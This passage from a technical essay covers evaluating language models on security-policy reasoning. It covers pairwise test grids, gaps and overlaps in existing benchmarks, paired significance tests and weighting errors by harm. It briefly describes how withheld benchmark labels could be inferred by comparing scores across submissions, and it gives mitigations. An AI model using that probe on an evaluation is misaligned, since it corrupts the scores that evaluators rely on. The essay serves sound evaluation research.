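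| Interacting policies | A bucket's policy and the organisation's | Filters at both ends of a route | The sender's policy and the receiver's |

The first row shows why one language isn't enough, since "deny wins" holds in AWS access policies but not in a first-match firewall.

The tester can examine each feature with the four manipulations already described: a minimal pair, a rewrite that keeps the meaning, a change of task and a withheld fact. Six features, four manipulations and three languages make 72 combinations.

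A smaller set can still include every pair of values, meaning every feature with every manipulation, every feature in every language, and every manipulation in every language. Here is one with 24 cases, where each cell gives the language to use:

| | Minimal pair | Rewrite | Change of task | Withheld fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deny precedence** | AWS | Firewall | Kubernetes | AWS |
| **Negated elements** | Firewall | Kubernetes | AWS | Firewall |
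| **Absent values** | Kubernetes | AWS | Firewall | Kubernetes |
| **Wildcards** | AWS | Firewall | Kubernetes | AWS |
| **Overlapping ranges** | Firewall | Kubernetes | AWS | Firewall |
| **Interacting policies** | Kubernetes | AWS | Firewall | Kubernetes |

All three languages appear in every row and every column, so no pair is missing. A smaller set would miss at least one pair, because each case covers only one of the 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a feature and a manipulation.

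### What pairwise selection misses

The 24 cases leave out the other 48 combinations. For example, they test absent values in an AWS policy only with a rewrite, so they exclude the two message-queue policies described earlier, which differ only in whether a sender can gain access by leaving out the topic. A model that couldn't tell those two policies apart could still get all 24 cases right.

*Access Control Policy Tool ACPT*, a presentation on a tool for testing policies, gives a smaller example with two kinds of user (faculty and students), two actions (write and view) and two resources (grades and records). Four tests can cover every pair of values, and eight cover every combination. If the four include faculty writing grades and faculty viewing records, the other two must be students viewing grades and students writing records, so no test checks whether students can write grades.

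How often such gaps hide a fault depends on how many conditions must occur together to trigger it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compared failures in several kinds of conventional software in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). Testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws in the 109 medical-device recalls that had enough detail to judge. In an open-source browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and no failure needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes that testing all pairs isn't enough but that covering all combinations of four to six values gives very strong assurance.

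Not all software fits that pattern. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports on train-control software with deliberately inserted faults. Tests that covered all pairs found 52% of the faults on average, and tests that covered all combinations of four found only 60%.

These findings may not apply to language models, because the method sorts values into classes and assumes that a correct result for one member of a class holds for the rest. A conventional policy evaluator treats `project-*` and `invoice-*` alike, but a model may not. The uneven scores on different versions of the same NetConfArena task suggest this risk. Each cell of the grid therefore needs several items with different names and wording.

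The grid also has the weakness of treating the six features as alternatives, so no case has to combine a Deny with a wildcard, although the payroll pair depends on both. It would be better to treat each feature as present or absent, which gives 2⁶ × 4 × 3 = 768 combinations. Covering every pair of values then takes at least 12 cases, every triple at least 24, and every combination of four at least 48. A few dozen cases can therefore test more combinations of features than they do in the simple grid.

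Two results from research on access rules could reduce the work of testing. Kuhn's *Vulnerability Hierarchies in Access Control Configurations* (2011) examines a hierarchy of faults in which a test for one kind always detects others too. *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing* describes how to build two sets of requests from a formal policy so that all requests in a set should get the same decision. The tester then doesn't have to work out the expected answer to each request.

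### Where existing test sets fall on the grid

Test sets usually come with counts of tasks or cloud resources, but these counts don't show how many items depend on a given rule feature. In Multi-IaC-Bench, for instance, the most common Terraform resource is the storage bucket, with 73 instances, but a bucket may have a policy with three interacting statements or no policy.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) compares how a language model working alone and a multi-step system translate 372 prose policies into Rego. Both produced output for only 77 of the policies. Of those 77, eight involved a Deny, five depended on who owned the resource, and nine depended on the resource's status.

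The main sets compare as follows, according to their documentation:

| Test set | Size | Provider or language | Rule features | Paired or single | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quacky's collection, used by Vatsa and colleagues | 587 policies, 41 of them originals | AWS | Deny, NotResource, wildcards, conditions | Originals with mutants | Solver |
| AutoCedar's reference cases, Vatsa and colleagues | 200 | Cedar | Authorization rules in designed domains | Single | Solver and reference policy |
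| Reparo, Mostofa and colleagues | 228 repositories | Cedar, OpenFGA, Rego | Conditions and relationships | Some paired requests | Tests written by models |
| *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* | 372 policies | Rego | Roles, ownership, status, Deny | Single | Tests of allowed and denied requests |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 30 scenarios | Mostly AWS | Resource settings, firewall rules, access policies | Paired | Policy engine |
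| IaC-Eval | 458 tasks | AWS, in Terraform | Resources and settings | Single | Rego checks |
| GenIaC-SecBench, Shaw | 100 prompts | AWS, Azure, Google Cloud, Kubernetes | Settings on scanners' lists | Single | Three scanners |
| Multi-IaC-Bench, Davidson and colleagues | 191 CDK items, plus CloudFormation and Terraform | AWS | Requested changes to a template | Before and after, both clean | Linter, Checkov, model as judge |
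| NetInspector-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | 2,224 | Campus, company and wide-area networks | Group membership, routes, times, bandwidth | Some paired | Labels in the synthetic data |
| Deception Benchmark, AWS | 14,822, of which 9,695 scored | Code in 16 languages | Flaws that a fix or the deployment can block | Paired | Reviewed labels, kept private |

(CDK is AWS's Cloud Development Kit, which describes infrastructure in ordinary programming languages.)

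Most of the test sets cover AWS, test single items and ask the model to write something from a description. The larger sets for cloud configuration test resources and settings more than what a policy allows or denies. Three sets pair their items thoroughly, but two of them test code review or policies that inspect Terraform plans, not access policies. Quacky's pairs are the closest to minimal pairs for access policies, but its mutants weren't written to look as secure as the originals.

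The test sets in the table appear to have some gaps. None is designed to test absent values or meaning-preserving rewrites of access policies, although some of Quacky's mutants happen to be equivalent to their originals. None focuses on rule order in a first-match firewall. NetInspector-Bench includes interacting policies, as does the Deception Benchmark to some extent, since a permission boundary there can block an attack. But no set seems to test what an AWS account permits once all its policies apply together.

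The test sets also overlap. Ten of Multi-IaC-Bench's source templates came from IaC-Eval, and most of the policies in the early test of GPT-4 came from Quacky's collection. Good results on two overlapping sets are weaker evidence than good results on two independent sets.

### How many items a comparison needs

A cell with only a few items can't support a comparison between models. Suppose a tester runs two models on the same scenarios. Scenarios that both models pass or both fail don't help to separate them, so an exact paired test looks only at the *d* scenarios on which they disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The most extreme result is that one model wins every time, and its two-sided p-value is

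**p = 2 × 0.5ᵈ**

The smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five disagreements and about 0.031 with six. With fewer than six, no result can be significant at the usual 5% level, however large the test set.

*Structured Decomposition* tests too few policies of some types to establish that the multi-step system outperforms the model alone. On the eight policies with a Deny, the model alone handled three correctly and the system seven, but this difference is not statistically significant. The system was right either on all four policies where the two disagreed, which gives a p-value of 0.125, or on five of six, which gives 0.22. The differences on ownership (two of five against five of five) and status (five of nine against nine of nine) are not significant either, with p-values of 0.25 and 0.125.

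Testing several models raises the number of disagreements needed for a significant result. Rodrigues and colleagues tested five models and used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the five p-values to be at most 0.01. That takes at least eight disagreements, and only gpt-4o, with nine, met the requirement.

To decide how many scenarios a test needs, the tester has to guess how often the models will disagree. Suppose model A alone succeeds on 15% of scenarios and model B alone on 5%, so they disagree on 20% and A is 10 points better. By a standard approximation, the test needs about 155 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap is 5 points and the models still disagree on 20% of scenarios, it needs about 625. Detecting a 10-point gap separately in each of the 24 cells would take about 3,700 scenarios in total.

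Running each scenario several times doesn't reduce these numbers much, because repeated runs don't add new scenarios. Rodrigues and colleagues analysed their results both by run and by scenario. For qwen3.6-plus, counting every run gave 16 disagreements, all against self-criticism, and a p-value below 0.0001. Counting scenarios gave five disagreements and a p-value of 0.0625. For o3-mini's gain in detection, the p-value was 0.0063 by run and 0.5 by scenario. Counting by run made the evidence look much stronger because the same few scenarios kept producing the same result. Repetition does make each scenario's result more dependable, and a statistical model that accounts for the grouping of runs by scenario can use every run.

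Missing results also limit which statistical tests can be used. In Shaw's data, no scenario had a usable result from all 12 model configurations, so Shaw could not use the classical Friedman test, which needs complete sets, and instead used the Skillings–Mack statistic, which allows gaps. It showed that the models differed overall, but after correction only 10 of the 66 pairs of configurations differed significantly on the 60 simple tasks, and 9 on the 40 complex ones.

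### Public items and withheld labels

AWS publishes the Deception Benchmark's samples without their labels so that later models can't recall the answers from training data. Someone could still try to learn a sample's label by changing only that answer between two submissions and comparing the scores. AWS also mixes in 5,127 samples that don't count toward the score, which makes about a third of such attempts fail. Limiting the number of submissions and rounding the scores would probably help more.

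Withholding the labels does little to protect a test set of access policies, because anyone with a solver can work out which requests a published policy allows. The tester has to withhold the policies or keep producing new ones. To build AutoCedar's 200 cases, Vatsa and colleagues designed the domains by hand and expanded their rules with a language model's help. A conventional compiler then turned each specification into a Cedar policy, and a model rewrote the specification as an ordinary request. With new names and rules, the same process could produce a new set for every test.

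The last step is the weak point because the rewriting model may change a rule's meaning. Translating the rewritten version back into a formal rule and comparing it with the original can catch some changes, but *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* treats passing this check as necessary, not sufficient, so a person should still read a sample.

Keeping a test set secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. Chauhan showed that many of Shaw's prompts asked for insecure settings, which was possible only because Shaw had released the data. A reasonable compromise is to publish old items with their labels each time a new set replaces them.

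### Weighting by frequency or by harm

An overall score depends on how many items of each kind the set contains. In Shaw's benchmark, prompts that asked for something insecure produced 73.2% of the findings on simple tasks and 18.8% on complex ones, so a different mix of prompts would have given a different total. People can also disagree about which kind an item is. Shaw and Chauhan classified 25 of the 100 prompts differently, so anyone who labels test items by rule feature should have a second person label them independently.

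One way to weight the results is by how often each feature occurs in practice. Suppose absent values matter in 2% of a company's policies, and a model gets 50% of those right and 98% of the others. Its weighted score is

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 98% ≈ 97%.

That is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right, but it hides the model's failure on absent values. If a mistake about an absent value does 100 times as much damage as any other, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 from those policies and 0.98 × 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02 from all the others, so about 98% of the harm would come from 2% of the policies.

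Both kinds of weight are hard to estimate. Public collections aren't a random sample of company policies, because people post to forums when something has gone wrong. Harm depends on what the policy protects and on whether the error exposes data or only locks out staff. Testers should therefore publish the score, number of items and direction of errors for every cell, so that each company can apply its own weights.

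### Whether a finite set can show understanding

A sceptic can object that no grid, however large, could establish that a model understands security rules, because a program that stored the right answers would pass any fixed set. Less extreme shortcuts could also pass if nobody tested for them. For example, the six features don't include misleading labels, so a model that relied on a label such as "ProjectDataOnly" could do well throughout the grid. The features also leave out some kinds of rule, such as obligations, which specify what a system must do when an event occurs. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) concerns a standard whose policies include obligations.

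This objection is right that passing a test doesn't prove understanding, and it counts against AWS's description of its benchmark as a measure of a model's intrinsic ability to understand code. But the objection is weaker when the test uses newly generated policies, because a model can't have memorized answers to policies that didn't exist when it was trained. To pass, it would need a method that works across all the policies the generator can produce.

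A finite test set can also refute the claim that a model reliably applies a rule. If a model fails 30 of 40 new items on absent values when the prompt contains every relevant fact, it doesn't reliably apply the rule for absent values, however well it scores on other items.

Success can support a narrower claim, that the model is reliable on a particular kind of policy. If a model makes no errors on *n* independent items drawn at random from that kind, the upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence, is

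**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

A model with a perfect score on 24 items could still have an error rate of almost 12%. Lowering that upper limit to below 1% takes about 300 items without an error. The limit applies only to policies like the ones tested, for example AWS policies with up to three statements and no conditions. An administrator who could accept an error rate up to that limit might let the model review such policies and send any policy with a condition to a solver.
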